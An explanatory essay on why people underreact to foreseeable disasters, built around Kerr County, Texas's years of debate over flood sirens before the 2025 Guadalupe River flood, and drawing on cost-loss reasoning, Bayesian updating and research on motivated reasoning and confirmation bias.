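# Why people underreact to foreseeable disasters: motivated reasoning, status-quo bias and the perception of risk

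## Foreseeable disasters and the test for underreaction

People underreact to a danger when they take less precaution than their own evidence and stakes justify. A disaster counts as foreseeable here if someone described the danger beforehand to people who could have prepared for it. Psychologists have proposed that people underreact because they resist conclusions they would hate to be true, give too little weight to events they have never lived through, stay with the arrangements they already have, and dread looking foolish over a false alarm. Each camp in the debate over dangers from artificial intelligence now uses these ideas to explain why the other is wrong.

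Kerr County, Texas, lies in an area nicknamed Flash Flood Alley. In 2016 its elected commissioners were considering a new flood warning system, and the sheriff, Rusty Hierholzer, wanted it to include outdoor sirens. As a deputy he had responded to a 1987 flood that killed ten teenagers from a camp in the next county, and he told the commissioners about "pulling kids out of trees", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Officials pushed for better warning system for years before deadly floods*. Much of the recorded opposition concerned the sirens, not the river. KSAT's *Kerr County leaders discussed river warning sirens for a decade* (2025) found in the meeting records that Commissioner Buster Baldwin dreaded the noise in the middle of the night and wondered whether the warning was for outsiders who build too close to the water. About fifty residents came to a public meeting, where the main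 worry was false alarms. The planners then dropped the sirens, as Tom Moser, then a commissioner, recalls in Michigan Public's *How flood sirens could have saved lives in Texas* (2025). In July 2025 the river rose more than 32 feet, and at least 119 people died in the county.

Many warnings are ignored in roughly this way. Someone describes a large harm, and others criticize details of the warning or the remedy. Each objection may be fair on its own, but nobody settles the matter by comparing the cost of preparing with the chance and size of the harm. Often the person giving the warning is also expected to prove that the disaster will happen, while nobody has to prove that it won't.

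### What does not count as underreaction

The definition of underreaction refers to a person's own evidence (what they knew or could easily have found out at the time) and their own stakes (what they stood to lose and cared about). A disaster alone therefore does not show that anyone underreacted.

Joan Connor, who is 82, survived the 2025 flood by clinging to a pergola in her front yard, and she and her husband moved back into the repaired house by Christmas. "We don't think a thing like that will happen again in our lifetime," she told The Texas Tribune (*We investigated development rules after the deadly 2025 Hill Country flood*, 2026). The house flooded again almost exactly a year after the first time. If a flood that size has a 1% chance each year, the chance of another within ten years is a little under 10%, so her estimate was reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong. The second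 flood is itself some evidence that 1% was too low. Whether she should have moved back is a separate question, because even a 10% chance of losing one's house or life may justify a good deal of trouble to avoid it. Someone who ignores a serious danger has underreacted even if they escape harm.

A lack of power can also look like underreaction. Kerr County hired an engineer, who listed more than 69 road crossings to monitor, according to the City of Kerrville's *City Council Minutes* (2016). The county then applied for a federal grant of $731,413 toward a $976,000 system, and the application still listed sirens as a possibility. State officials rejected the application because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan, and when the county tried again, they gave priority to places damaged by Hurricane Harvey, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The case for underreaction is stronger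 in 2021, when the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic money and spent none of it on flood warnings. Even then, the Tribune could not establish whether the commissioners knew they could spend it that way.

People may also knowingly accept a risk. Residents who know how dangerously the river can flood, and who still prefer quiet nights and low taxes, have not obviously made a mistake. They may just value things differently from the sheriff. But this defense works best when people accept a risk to themselves. Many of those who sleep beside the Guadalupe are campers and visitors who cannot vote in Kerr County. Baldwin's question about whom the warning was for therefore counts against him, because a public official presumably has a stake in the lives of guests too.

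### The cost-loss rule

To say that someone did too little, we need a standard for how much is enough. The simplest comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p. Skipping the precaution loses p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the case where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The forecast user should then act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 10%. An 11% forecast is therefore reason to act, even though the bad weather probably won't come.

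A disaster can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. A precaution that costs 1 million and prevents a loss of 1 billion has a cost-to-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.001, so it pays at any probability above 0.1%. If the true probability is 1%, skipping the precaution saves 1 million but loses 10 million on average. "It probably won't happen" is true at both 1% and 40%, but the precaution pays at both, so the statement is not a reason to skip it. A person who wants the disaster to be more likely than not before paying has set the threshold 500 times too high, and one who wants 95% certainty has set it 950 times too high.

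The rule depends on some assumptions, and real disputes are often about them. One is that the precaution works. If it prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is ten times higher. Another is that somebody can estimate the loss. A third is that the money has no better use, because the rule compares a precaution only with doing nothing.

Kerr County shows how much these matter. Suppose a life is valued at $10 million, a round number for easy arithmetic, and a flood kills ten people, as in 1987. (Using the 2025 toll would introduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was.) On these assumptions, the $976,000 system is worth its cost if the chance of such a flood during its working life exceeds about 1%, provided it saves everyone. If it saves one person in ten, the threshold is about 10%. In 2026 local officials estimated that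 a fuller system would cost at least $14 million, according to Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026). At that price, the threshold is 14% if everyone is saved. If only one person in ten is saved, the system costs more than the benefit from one such flood, even if that flood is certain.

People disagree about how well sirens work. The volunteer fire department in Comfort, downstream, put up two for $70,000 and credits them with saving lives in 2025, KSAT reported. A Kerr County resident said in CBS News' *A year after catastrophic floods, Texas expands warning sirens* that nobody could have heard one in such a storm. There may also have been better uses for the money. Most of the pandemic funds went to a radio system for the sheriff and the fire services, which presumably saves lives too. Baldwin called the warning system "a little extravagant for Kerr County", in the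 transcript that emptywheel's *Children Died to Own the Libs* (2025) reproduces, but a cost-loss argument also needs an estimate of the loss.

### How far a warning should move a belief

The rule requires a probability, and people rarely have one ready. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. Bayesian updating means changing that probability by as much as the strength of the evidence warrants. That strength is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim were true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

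Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, has an example that joins this to the cost-loss rule. Freezing days come one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. With no forecast the chance is 3.3%, below the 10% threshold, so the user should leave things alone. Now a warning arrives. Stephenson calls the share of freezes that a warning precedes the hit rate, H, and the share of harmless days that also get a warning the false alarm rate, F. Acting on the warnings beats never acting when

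H/F > [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s],

where r is C/L and s is the base rate, here 1/30. With these numbers the right-hand side is 29/9, or about 3.2. Updating gives the same answer: prior odds of 1 to 29, multiplied by 3.2, come to 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%.

A warning system can keep average losses as low as possible even when most of its warnings are false. In Stephenson's example, a forecasting system of moderate skill produces the lowest average loss when it raises the alarm on 8% of harmless days. Because harmless days are so common, about five warnings in six are then false. A user who mainly wants to avoid the worst months does better with false alarms on 23% of harmless days. That setting catches about three quarters of the freezes, compared with fewer than half at the 8% setting.

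The same paper partly supports the residents who feared false alarms. As events become extremely rare, forecasts of them usually get worse, and the average loss comes to depend more on false alarms than on hits. In that limit, a warning system beats doing nothing only if it warns much less often than the event occurs. The size of a disaster is therefore not enough to decide whether to listen to a warning, because the warner's record also matters.

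### The objection from tiny probabilities

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small enough probability, the rule seems to require action on any catastrophe anyone can imagine. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that, multiplied by the tiny probability you assign to his honesty, it exceeds the value of the wallet.

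The usual first reply is that most warnings concern much larger probabilities than this. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners can fly on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators. Someone who thought airlines overspend on this would still be applying the cost-loss rule and disputing only the figures. The post concedes that odds like 1 in 10^60 may need different treatment. It also notes that a risk can easily be made to look negligible by dividing it into small parts. By the post's rough estimate, failing to look both ways before crossing a road adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury each time, and a person who dismissed each of these small risks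 would never look.

A commenter under the post argues that the problem is probabilities that somebody more or less made up. Asteroid risks are minute but based on observation, while there is no evidence that the mugger is honest. The post's author replies that one should account for this doubt by starting from a skeptical prior, and then act on the resulting probability. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a reply based on symmetry. They argue that one may discount the tiny chance if there are many other possibilities like it, such as a stranger who would reward you just as richly for refusing. This reasoning rules out a precaution that seems as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, but it doesn't rule out river sirens.

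These replies work well for floods and engines, but less well for a danger with no track record. An estimate made by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. The error could go in either direction, so it is no reason to assume the low end, but two careful people can reach very different estimates.

*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a Substack essay, claims that people raise the objection mostly when a conclusion would require them to change their own lives, even when the risk is around 10%. The essay has no data for this, but an experiment could test it.

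### Wishes, defaults and the bar for proof

The essay alleges motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish for a conclusion, apart from the evidence, affects whether they believe it. The wish might change which evidence they look for or how hard they test it (the psychologist Thomas Gilovich contrasts asking "can I believe this?" with asking "must I?"). Either way, the belief moves by a different amount than updating would warrant. This is hard to spot from outside because two people with different priors can read the same report and still disagree widely, even if neither wishes for a particular conclusion.

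A standard of proof is how much evidence a person requires before accepting a claim or acting on it. People often confuse the standard for belief with the standard for action. A resident might need a probability of 50% or well above to believe that a flood will come this decade, but buying a siren is justified once the probability exceeds C/L, the siren's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If C/L is lower than the threshold for belief, the resident can consistently doubt the flood and vote for the siren.

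Status-quo bias is preferring an option because it is the current or default one. Kerr County had no sirens, so supporters had to make the case for installing them. One test is whether the same residents would have voted to remove sirens that had stood for twenty years. If not, and if the cost of changing over doesn't explain why they would keep existing sirens but not install new ones, the default partly explains their choice.

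### What each kind of evidence can show

The cost-loss rule is theoretical. Theory can show that a reaction would be a mistake under stated assumptions and predict what we should observe if wishes or defaults influenced people's reactions, but it cannot show how common the mistake is.

Laboratory experiments are the best way to identify causes. An experimenter can give two groups the same evidence, make the conclusion welcome to one and unwelcome to the other, and assign people at random. Any reliable difference between the groups then comes from whether people wanted the conclusion to be true. But these experiments are artificial, because the stakes are small and an hour with a questionnaire is not much like nine years of county meetings.

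Surveys reach more people but record only what they say. The Texas Tribune found that when Kerr County asked residents about the pandemic money, 42% of the 180 responses favored rejecting all of it, largely on political grounds. This shows what the people who replied thought about the money, but it is little evidence of what the rest of the county's roughly 53,000 residents thought, and no evidence of what anyone thought of the river.

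Field studies look at what people do with their own houses and money, so they don't rely on what people say they would do, but the same act can have many motives. The Texas Tribune reported that some families rebuilt by the Guadalupe because of ties going back generations, or because selling would have meant a heavy loss. An observer who counted only rebuilt houses could not tell these families from owners who had misjudged the risk.

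Disaster inquiries establish who knew what, and when, from what people said or wrote before they knew the outcome. But warnings that came to nothing get no inquiry, so reports on ignored warnings cannot be used to estimate what share of all warnings deserved attention. Hindsight bias makes this worse, since a 2016 vote on sirens looks very different to someone who knows about the 2025 disaster.

Trials of remedies assign some people to receive a drill, a message or a subsidy and compare them with people who receive none. Kerr County's recent history shows why the comparison group matters. By June 2026 the county had eight new sirens. When the river flooded again in July, three of the sirens sounded and at least two people died that week, far fewer than the year before, according to KSAT's *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County* (2026). The sirens may not explain the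 difference, because the flood was not the same, phones received alerts that had not gone out in 2025, and people remembered the earlier disaster. Mallonee (2026), in *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*, describes a man who checked the river authority's new tracking website at midnight, found it reassuring and went to bed. A neighbor's phone call woke him four hours later. A randomized trial could separate such influences, but even a remedy that works does not show why people had failed to act before, since a drill may help people who were never biased.

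## Theories of how a wish changes a belief, and when doubt is rational

Wanting a river to be safe is not enough to make someone believe it is. A theory of motivated reasoning therefore has to explain how a wish changes a belief, and why the belief often moves only part of the way toward what the person wants.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a dispassionate observer, and adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories for facts and rules that would support it, and combine what they find into new theories. For example, a homeowner who wants to stay by the river remembers the years when the water stopped at the fence, and works out why the bend upstream protects the house. All of this may be true, but he is wrong to think he has been objective, because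 with a different wish he would have remembered different years.

The need to justify a belief also limits how far a wish can change it. Kunda and two colleagues led extraverts and introverts to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed. Both groups shifted their self-descriptions toward the favored trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. If Kunda is right, wishes should change beliefs most where the evidence leaves room for argument. A homeowner can much more easily dispute a warning about a once-in-a-century flood, on a river with only sixty years of records, than deny a flood that has already reached the kitchen.

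Kunda distinguishes such directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer, from accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is. A person can have both at once. In one study she reviews, people who expected to go on a date with one of three strangers paid more attention to that stranger and remembered more about him or her, but they also described that stranger more favorably. Kunda's explanation is that they wanted to know what their date was like and also wanted that person to be nice. Trying hard to be accurate helps only people who know a better way of reasoning and think of using it.

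A wish can change a belief about a danger even when the wish concerns something else. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss a coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy. He might resist the news because it spoils his enjoyment, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how he sees himself. A Kerr County resident who distrusts federal money could likewise resist a flood report because of what accepting it would commit him to politically, even if he has no strong feelings about the river. More data about the river might then do little to persuade him. Psychologists haven't settled whether identity is behind all motivated reasoning. The review by Hutmacher and colleagues also cites signs of motivated reasoning in abstract learning tasks unrelated to anyone's sense of self.

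### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Epley and Gilovich (2016) argue in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, much as Kunda does, that people reason their way toward what they want to believe. Gilovich uses two questions to explain how this reasoning can go wrong even if no single step looks dishonest. People ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, so some supporting evidence is enough to accept it, but they ask whether they must believe an unwelcome one, so any remaining reason for doubt is enough to reject it.

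The question people ask affects which evidence they look for, because people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. Kunda cites a study in which people who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people who were asked whether they were introverted. Someone who asks "Is the dam safe?" will therefore tend to think of reasons why it is safe. Kunda suggests that a wish may only determine which question people ask, and that ordinary habits of thought then lead them to a biased answer. She leaves open whether a wish also makes people keep asking questions after a disappointing answer, such as whether the method was faulty and then whether the researcher was incompetent.

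The question also affects how closely people check what they find. Suppose five studies of the dam are reassuring and five are alarming, and two in each group have a serious flaw that only a careful reader would notice. Someone who reads only the alarming studies carefully will throw out two of them and be left with five reassuring studies and three alarming ones. His criticisms are correct, since both flaws are real. His error is motivated skepticism, testing an unwelcome claim harder than an equally supported welcome one. Other people can't detect it unless they know how he read the reassuring studies.

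A wish can also affect when people stop looking at evidence. If engineers' reports on the dam arrive one at a time, each equally likely to reassure or to alarm, a man who hopes the dam is safe might read up to four and stop at the first reassuring one. He has a 15 in 16 chance of finding one, so he will call the dam safe 94% of the time. A man who hopes to see it condemned, and stops at the first alarming report, will call it dangerous just as often. The bias comes from treating one welcome report as if it settled the matter, rather than from stopping early in itself. A careful reasoner might also stop after the fourth report, but he would still count the three alarming ones before it.

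### Comfort now against losses later

False beliefs about danger can harm the people who hold them, so economists have asked why people keep them. Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as goods and assets that people consume, invest in and produce from the information they have. They cite surveys in which 90% of respondents expected house prices in their city to rise over the next several years. On average, respondents expected their own homes to gain 9 to 15% a year for ten years, which would multiply the starting price by between 2.4 and 4. Such a belief is pleasant to hold but may ruin someone who borrows against the expected gains.

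Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker put this trade-off into a formal model in 2005. People in the model get pleasure or dread from what they expect as well as from what happens. They hold the beliefs that give them the most well-being over time, given that they will also act on those beliefs. A little optimism usually makes them better off. It improves their mood at once, while a slightly wrong belief tends to produce a decision that is almost as good as the best one.

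A made-up example illustrates this kind of trade. A homeowner's evidence puts the chance of a flood this year at 5%. The flood would cost her $100,000, and she can prevent the whole loss for $2,000, so by the cost-loss rule she should pay if the chance exceeds 2%. Each percentage point of risk she believes in also causes her $100 worth of worry, whether or not the house is protected. If she believes the true figure, protection and worry together cost her $2,500. If she convinces herself that there is no risk, she has no worry but doesn't buy protection, and loses $5,000 on average. She does best if she convinces herself that the chance is just over 2%, because she still buys protection but worries less, and her total cost is about $2,200.

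Now suppose that only a levee can stop the flood, that her share would still be $2,000, and that her vote has one chance in 10,000 of deciding whether the county builds it. Voting the wrong way costs her about 30 cents on average, while complete denial saves her $500 of worry. If every voter chooses denial, nobody builds the levee, and each household is $2,500 a year worse off on average, even after counting the worry it avoided. We should therefore expect people to be most wishful about dangers they can do little about alone, which include many of the largest ones.

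So higher stakes can make a person more or less realistic, depending on what is at stake. If her own decision matters more, a false belief does her more harm, and she should become more realistic. If the disaster becomes more frightening but her power over it stays the same, she should become less realistic. In the example, once each point of risk causes more than $1,500 of worry, she does best by denying the flood altogether, even when she could protect her own house. When people are paid for accurate estimates, false beliefs lose them money, so payment should reduce wishful thinking (judging a bad outcome less likely, or a good one more likely, because of how one would feel about it). If self-deception takes effort, ambiguous evidence should increase wishful thinking, since a few old flood marks are easier to explain away than a reading on a gauge.

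One difficulty with such models is that the homeowner seems to need the true figure of 5% to work out how far to deceive herself. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, answers that the calculation is unconscious. In his model, the mind first uses Bayesian updating to work out how probable each hypothesis is. It then weighs what the person would gain or lose by accepting each one if it were true and if it were false. The hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief.

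Rigoli's arithmetic implies that motivated reasoning could produce too much alarm as well as too little. In his example, a person's evidence gives a dramatic change in the climate only a 20% chance. Accepting that the change will happen is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, or 3.6 on average. If accepting the opposite is worth only 2 on average, she will believe in the change even though her evidence makes it unlikely. The cost-loss rule fits into the same scheme. Suppose that accepting a danger always means spending C on a precaution, and that dismissing it means losing L if the danger is real. A person who follows Rigoli's procedure will then *believe* in the danger whenever its probability exceeds C/L, even if that probability is only 1%.

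### A motive as an extra piece of evidence

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, uses a simpler model, in which people don't distort their beliefs for any purpose. They update as a Bayesian would, except that they act as if they had received one more signal in favor of the belief they prefer. Thaler applies the model to whether a news source is truthful. For a danger, the same formula is

log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(strength of the evidence) + φ × [m(danger) − m(safe)].

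The odds are the odds that the danger is real. The function m measures how attractive each belief is, and φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility, measures how much that attractiveness affects the person. If φ is zero, the last term is zero and the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating. Because the terms are logarithms, a negative motive term divides the odds by a number greater than one.

Suppose a woman gives a danger a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds should rise to 5 to 9, or 36%. If she dislikes that conclusion enough to divide the odds by four, they become 5 to 36, or 12%, so fairly strong evidence has hardly changed her mind. Whether this leads to underreaction depends on the precaution. If C/L is 20%, her dislike of the conclusion leads her to skip a precaution that the evidence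 supports. If C/L is 5%, she should take the precaution at either probability.

How often the motive operates makes a large difference to the final belief. In Thaler's model, the motive distorts how people handle new information. Thaler mentions a similar model by Guy Mayraz in which it distorts the prior. Suppose the woman starts at 10% and receives two independent warnings, each five times likelier if the danger is real. Without a motive, she reaches 74%. If the motive divides her odds by four just once, she reaches 41%. If it does so after each warning, she reaches only 15%. In that last case, a weak warning would even reassure her, since one only three times likelier if the danger is real would lower her estimate from 10% to 8%.

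In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person who has more to lose from a false belief should hold a more accurate one. But Thaler's formula does not make φ shrink as the potential harm from an error grows, so it allows for a homeowner who stays just as wishful when her own house is at risk.

### Doubting a warning without wishing it false

A person who barely reacts to an alarm may have no wish to disbelieve it. Kunda recounts that in the 1970s critics argued that every experiment claiming to show motivated reasoning could be explained by participants' existing beliefs, which made some conclusions seem more plausible to them. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) challenges a modern version of this argument, that people reasonably scrutinize a claim more closely when it contradicts a large body of earlier evidence. For example, if a bathroom scale shows that someone has gained forty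 pounds overnight, she should suspect the scale.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose a man gives a danger a prior probability of 10%, then hears an alarm from a source he knows little about and thinks has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source would sound the alarm in 80% of dangerous cases and 16% of safe ones, so its alarm would be five times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one, as in the earlier example. An unreliable source would sound the alarm half the time, whether or not there was danger.

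If the danger is real, the chance of an alarm is the average of 80% and 50%, which is 65%. If there is no danger, it is the average of 16% and 50%, which is 33%. An alarm is therefore only about twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, so hearing one raises his probability of danger from 10% to 18%. If he had been certain that the source was reliable, it would have risen to 36%.

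He should also trust the source less. Given his prior, a reliable source would sound an alarm about 22% of the time (80% of the dangerous tenth of cases, plus 16% of the rest), while an unreliable one would do so 50% of the time. An alarm therefore suggests that the source is unreliable, and his trust falls from 50% to 31%. If the source had reported that all was well, his trust would have risen to 61%. He comes to trust people who reassure him more than people who alarm him, even though no wish is involved. For a neighbor who began with a 90% probability of danger, the same alarm would raise trust in the source from 50% to 60%. Thaler mentions models of this kind by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which people with different priors rationally come to trust different news outlets.

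Rational doubt can easily turn into an error, though. The 18% figure already allows for the chance that the source is unreliable. Suppose the man now decides that the alarm shows the source is untrustworthy, and reconsiders the same alarm using his new trust of 31%. His estimate would fall to 14%, because he would have used his prior twice, first to lower his trust in the source and then to discount its report. This mistake is probably common in arguments about warnings, and people can make it without preferring either answer.

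### Telling the two apart

The woman with the motive ended at 12%. A person with no motive who gave the source a 17% chance of being reliable would also end at 12%. Someone who observed each person's belief only once couldn't tell which of them had the motive. Hutmacher and colleagues list this problem as one of the field's open questions.

The two theories make different predictions about surprising good news. When someone who expects safety hears an alarm, both predict that she will doubt it, because the news is surprising and unwelcome. But an all-clear would both surprise and please someone who dreads a flood and is fairly sure that one is coming. She should distrust the all-clear if surprise causes doubt, but eagerly accept it if her wishes determine what she doubts. Kunda reports a result from her own work that supports the surprise theory. People examined an implausible claim that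 caffeine is good for one's health about as critically as others examined a threatening claim about caffeine.

Another test is to add independent sources. If enough separate people warn the man in the example, he should start to believe them. After five warnings, each from someone with the same 50% chance of being reliable, he should put the probability at about 77%. If he finds a new reason to dismiss each person, distrust of an unknown source no longer fully explains his doubt. Five warnings from one source, or from five people who read the same report, are a weaker test, because he may reasonably think they share the same fault.

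Thaler's solution is to give people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Each participant answers a factual question with a number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then receives a message that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower. The message comes either from a source that is always right or from one that is always wrong, and she has to judge which. Her estimate implies that both sources were equally likely to send that message, so she has no reason to change her trust in the source. If she trusts the message more when she likes it, her prior cannot explain why. Thaler found this pattern among about 1,000 Americans, who answered mostly political questions. This is good evidence that wishes can affect trust. But real warnings do carry information, so the method cannot show whether a particular commissioner's doubts about a flood warning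 were motivated.

Kunda relied partly on physical evidence. People who freely agree to argue for something they oppose tend to shift their opinions toward what they argued. A tranquilizer prevents this shift, which is hard to explain if people are only calmly inferring their opinions from their own behavior. However, people in this situation may feel foolish about something they have done, and a warning about a river may not cause the same kind of discomfort.

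Jettinghoff argues that rational doubt explains only part of what people do. In his studies, people also counted an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when it favored what they wanted to believe. This is a problem for the Bayesian explanation, though perhaps not a decisive one. The man in the example also came to think more highly of the source that reassured him, so a Bayesian may give somewhat more credit to weak evidence that agrees with what he already believes. The favoritism counts against the Bayesian explanation only if it is larger than people's prior beliefs can account for.

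Someone can pass these tests by updating correctly on every new warning and still hold a motivated belief, because Bayesian updating takes the prior as given. A prior of 10% may itself come from years of selectively remembering the floods that stopped at the fence. It therefore helps to ask people where their prior came from, since others can check an answer such as "It has flooded twice in sixty years."

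### When people think unequal standards are right

In all the theories so far, a wish interferes with judgment, and in Kunda's, people also hide the interference from themselves. Some people, however, seem to think it is right to believe certain things on less evidence.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave people short stories in which the evidence pointed one way and a moral consideration the other. In one, the police find cocaine in the college room of Adam's old friend John, who begs Adam to believe that it isn't his. Adam then learns that John has no roommate and has been seen with drug dealers. Participants estimated what an impartial artificial intelligence would conclude from everything Adam knew, and then reported what Adam ought to believe. Across the studies, the beliefs people recommended leaned further toward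 the morally attractive conclusion than their estimates of the impartial one did, which suggests they didn't think that only evidence mattered.

Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people defend such a belief in two ways. One is to change the standard of proof, so that a loyal friend needs a great deal of evidence to think badly of John but only a little to think well of him. By that standard, people can still say that Adam has enough evidence for his belief. The other is to accept that the evidence is poor but hold that Adam should believe in John anyway, because that is what friends do. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, a later review by Cusimano and Lombrozo, describes participants who read about a newlywed who had evidence that his marriage had a 70% chance of ending in divorce. The participants judged him more justified in putting the chance at 0% than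 at 70%.

A flood warning can raise the same kind of conflict. A resident may feel disloyal believing that the commissioners, who are also his neighbors, have left the town in danger. Someone who campaigns for sirens may feel irresponsible doubting the flood when children sleep by the river. Each then asks the other side for more evidence, for a moral reason. The campaigner's reason does support installing sirens, since the harm from a missed flood lowers the probability at which a precaution is worth taking, but it has no bearing on how likely the flood is. Cusimano and Lombrozo make this distinction for vaccines. Values may determine how much evidence officials should demand before distributing a vaccine, but many scholars hold that values should not determine whether scientists believe it is safe.

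Practical considerations can also seem to justify optimism, depending on the timing. The review describes a study in which participants thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about the odds, but that someone who had already opened one should be overconfident, because confidence would keep her going. Warnings often reach people at that later stage, after they have bought the house or built the camp. Optimism may well help a shopkeeper through a bad year, but it is less useful to a family on a flood plain, because their confidence can't change whether the river rises and affects only how well they prepare.

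Jettinghoff asked people which influences on belief they approved of. Many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals guide their factual beliefs alongside accuracy. Those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, and those who disapproved did not. However, even those who disapproved counted anecdotes as evidence selectively when they had a moral motive. If this holds outside the laboratory, some people who dismiss a warning already know they are biased and think the bias is justified, so pointing it out may not change their minds.

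## Laboratory experiments on unwelcome evidence

People who dislike a conclusion usually also think it unlikely, so an experiment on motivated reasoning has to separate the two.

### Checking bad news harder

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. The test strip never changed color. The experimenters had told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students with the bad result took longer to accept it as final and were more likely to repeat the test.

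The students checked bad news more carefully, but a student with no preference about the result might do the same. If 5% of people have a deficiency and a test is right 90% of the time, a good result would lower the chance of having it to under 1%, so a second test would add little. A bad result would raise the chance to about 32%, which would leave the student unsure, and using another strip takes little effort. A problem with a correct answer makes it easier to tell whether a wish affects how well people reason.

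*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) used a logic puzzle that Peter Wason had devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. You need E, because an odd number behind it would break the rule, and 7, because a vowel behind it would too. You don't need 4, because a consonant behind it wouldn't break the rule. Only about 20% of people solve the puzzle. The usual mistakes are to turn over the 4 and to forget the 7.

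Dawson and her colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire about how emotional they were, which placed nearly everyone clearly in a high or low group. The students then read about a study of monks and rabbis. Some had to test the rule that all the men with low emotionality had died early, and others had to test the same rule about high emotionality. Each of the four cards represented one of the men, and the cards showed "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". To test the rule about low emotionality, a student had to pick "low" and "late death".

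Of the 24 students whose rule implied an early death for people like themselves, 11 (46%) chose the right pair, compared with two of the other 20 (10%). Choosing two cards at random would succeed one time in six, so the unthreatened students did slightly worse than guessing. Nearly everyone in both groups picked the first card, but the groups differed in whether they also picked the card for the man who died late. Because the experimenters assigned the rules at random, and each rule threatened some students but not others, the difference can't come from the wording of the rule or from one type of student being better at logic.

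A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes that the students supplied, such as "All women are bad drivers". Students could now pick as many cards as they liked. Of those testing an unflattering rule about their own group, 52% succeeded, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain this, since students who tested a flattering rule about their own group did no better than the rest. Prior belief might explain part of it. A woman probably knows many women who drive well, so she may doubt the rule before she starts, and doubt helps even without a personal motive. Dawson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tested a claim about a drug. About 35% chose correctly when they were told that the company was disreputable and instructed to look for exceptions, although they had no personal reason to want the claim to be false.

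The first experiment had 44 students, so its result is imprecise. A rough calculation from its figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 60 percentage points for the gap. The second experiment partially replicates the first, but the same team ran it at the same university, so a large replication by another team would be valuable.

In both experiments, people reasoned better about the claim they disliked. The unthreatened students made the error that matters for disasters. Suppose the residents below a dam want to believe that every dam of its design is sound. To test this, they should check whether any dams that failed had that design. If they reason like the unthreatened students, they will instead collect examples of sound dams.

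Paying people doesn't seem to stop them from favoring confirming information. Dawson and colleagues note that people offered cash rewards for solving the puzzle are motivated but mostly fail. In *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*, Jones and Sugden adapted the puzzle so that people bought information before making a decision. They found a strong preference for confirming information, which persisted as people gained experience.

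Someone who checks an unwelcome claim more carefully may still end up accepting it. Dawson and colleagues report that in their other experiments, reluctant people accepted unwelcome conclusions after careful scrutiny if the evidence was solid. This fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

### Political opinions

In politics, people's wishes are especially hard to separate from their existing beliefs. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Everyone read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding, so that neither finding always had the better method. Both sides still found the study that agreed with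 them more convincing, and both said their views had become stronger.

The two sides in this experiment wanted different answers, but they also had different prior beliefs. Those beliefs could explain why each side distrusted the opposing study, so the result doesn't show that wishes were responsible. Thaler therefore lists the experiment among demonstrations of a bias toward what people already believe. The claim that both sides became more extreme is even weaker because it relies on people's own reports of how their opinions had changed.

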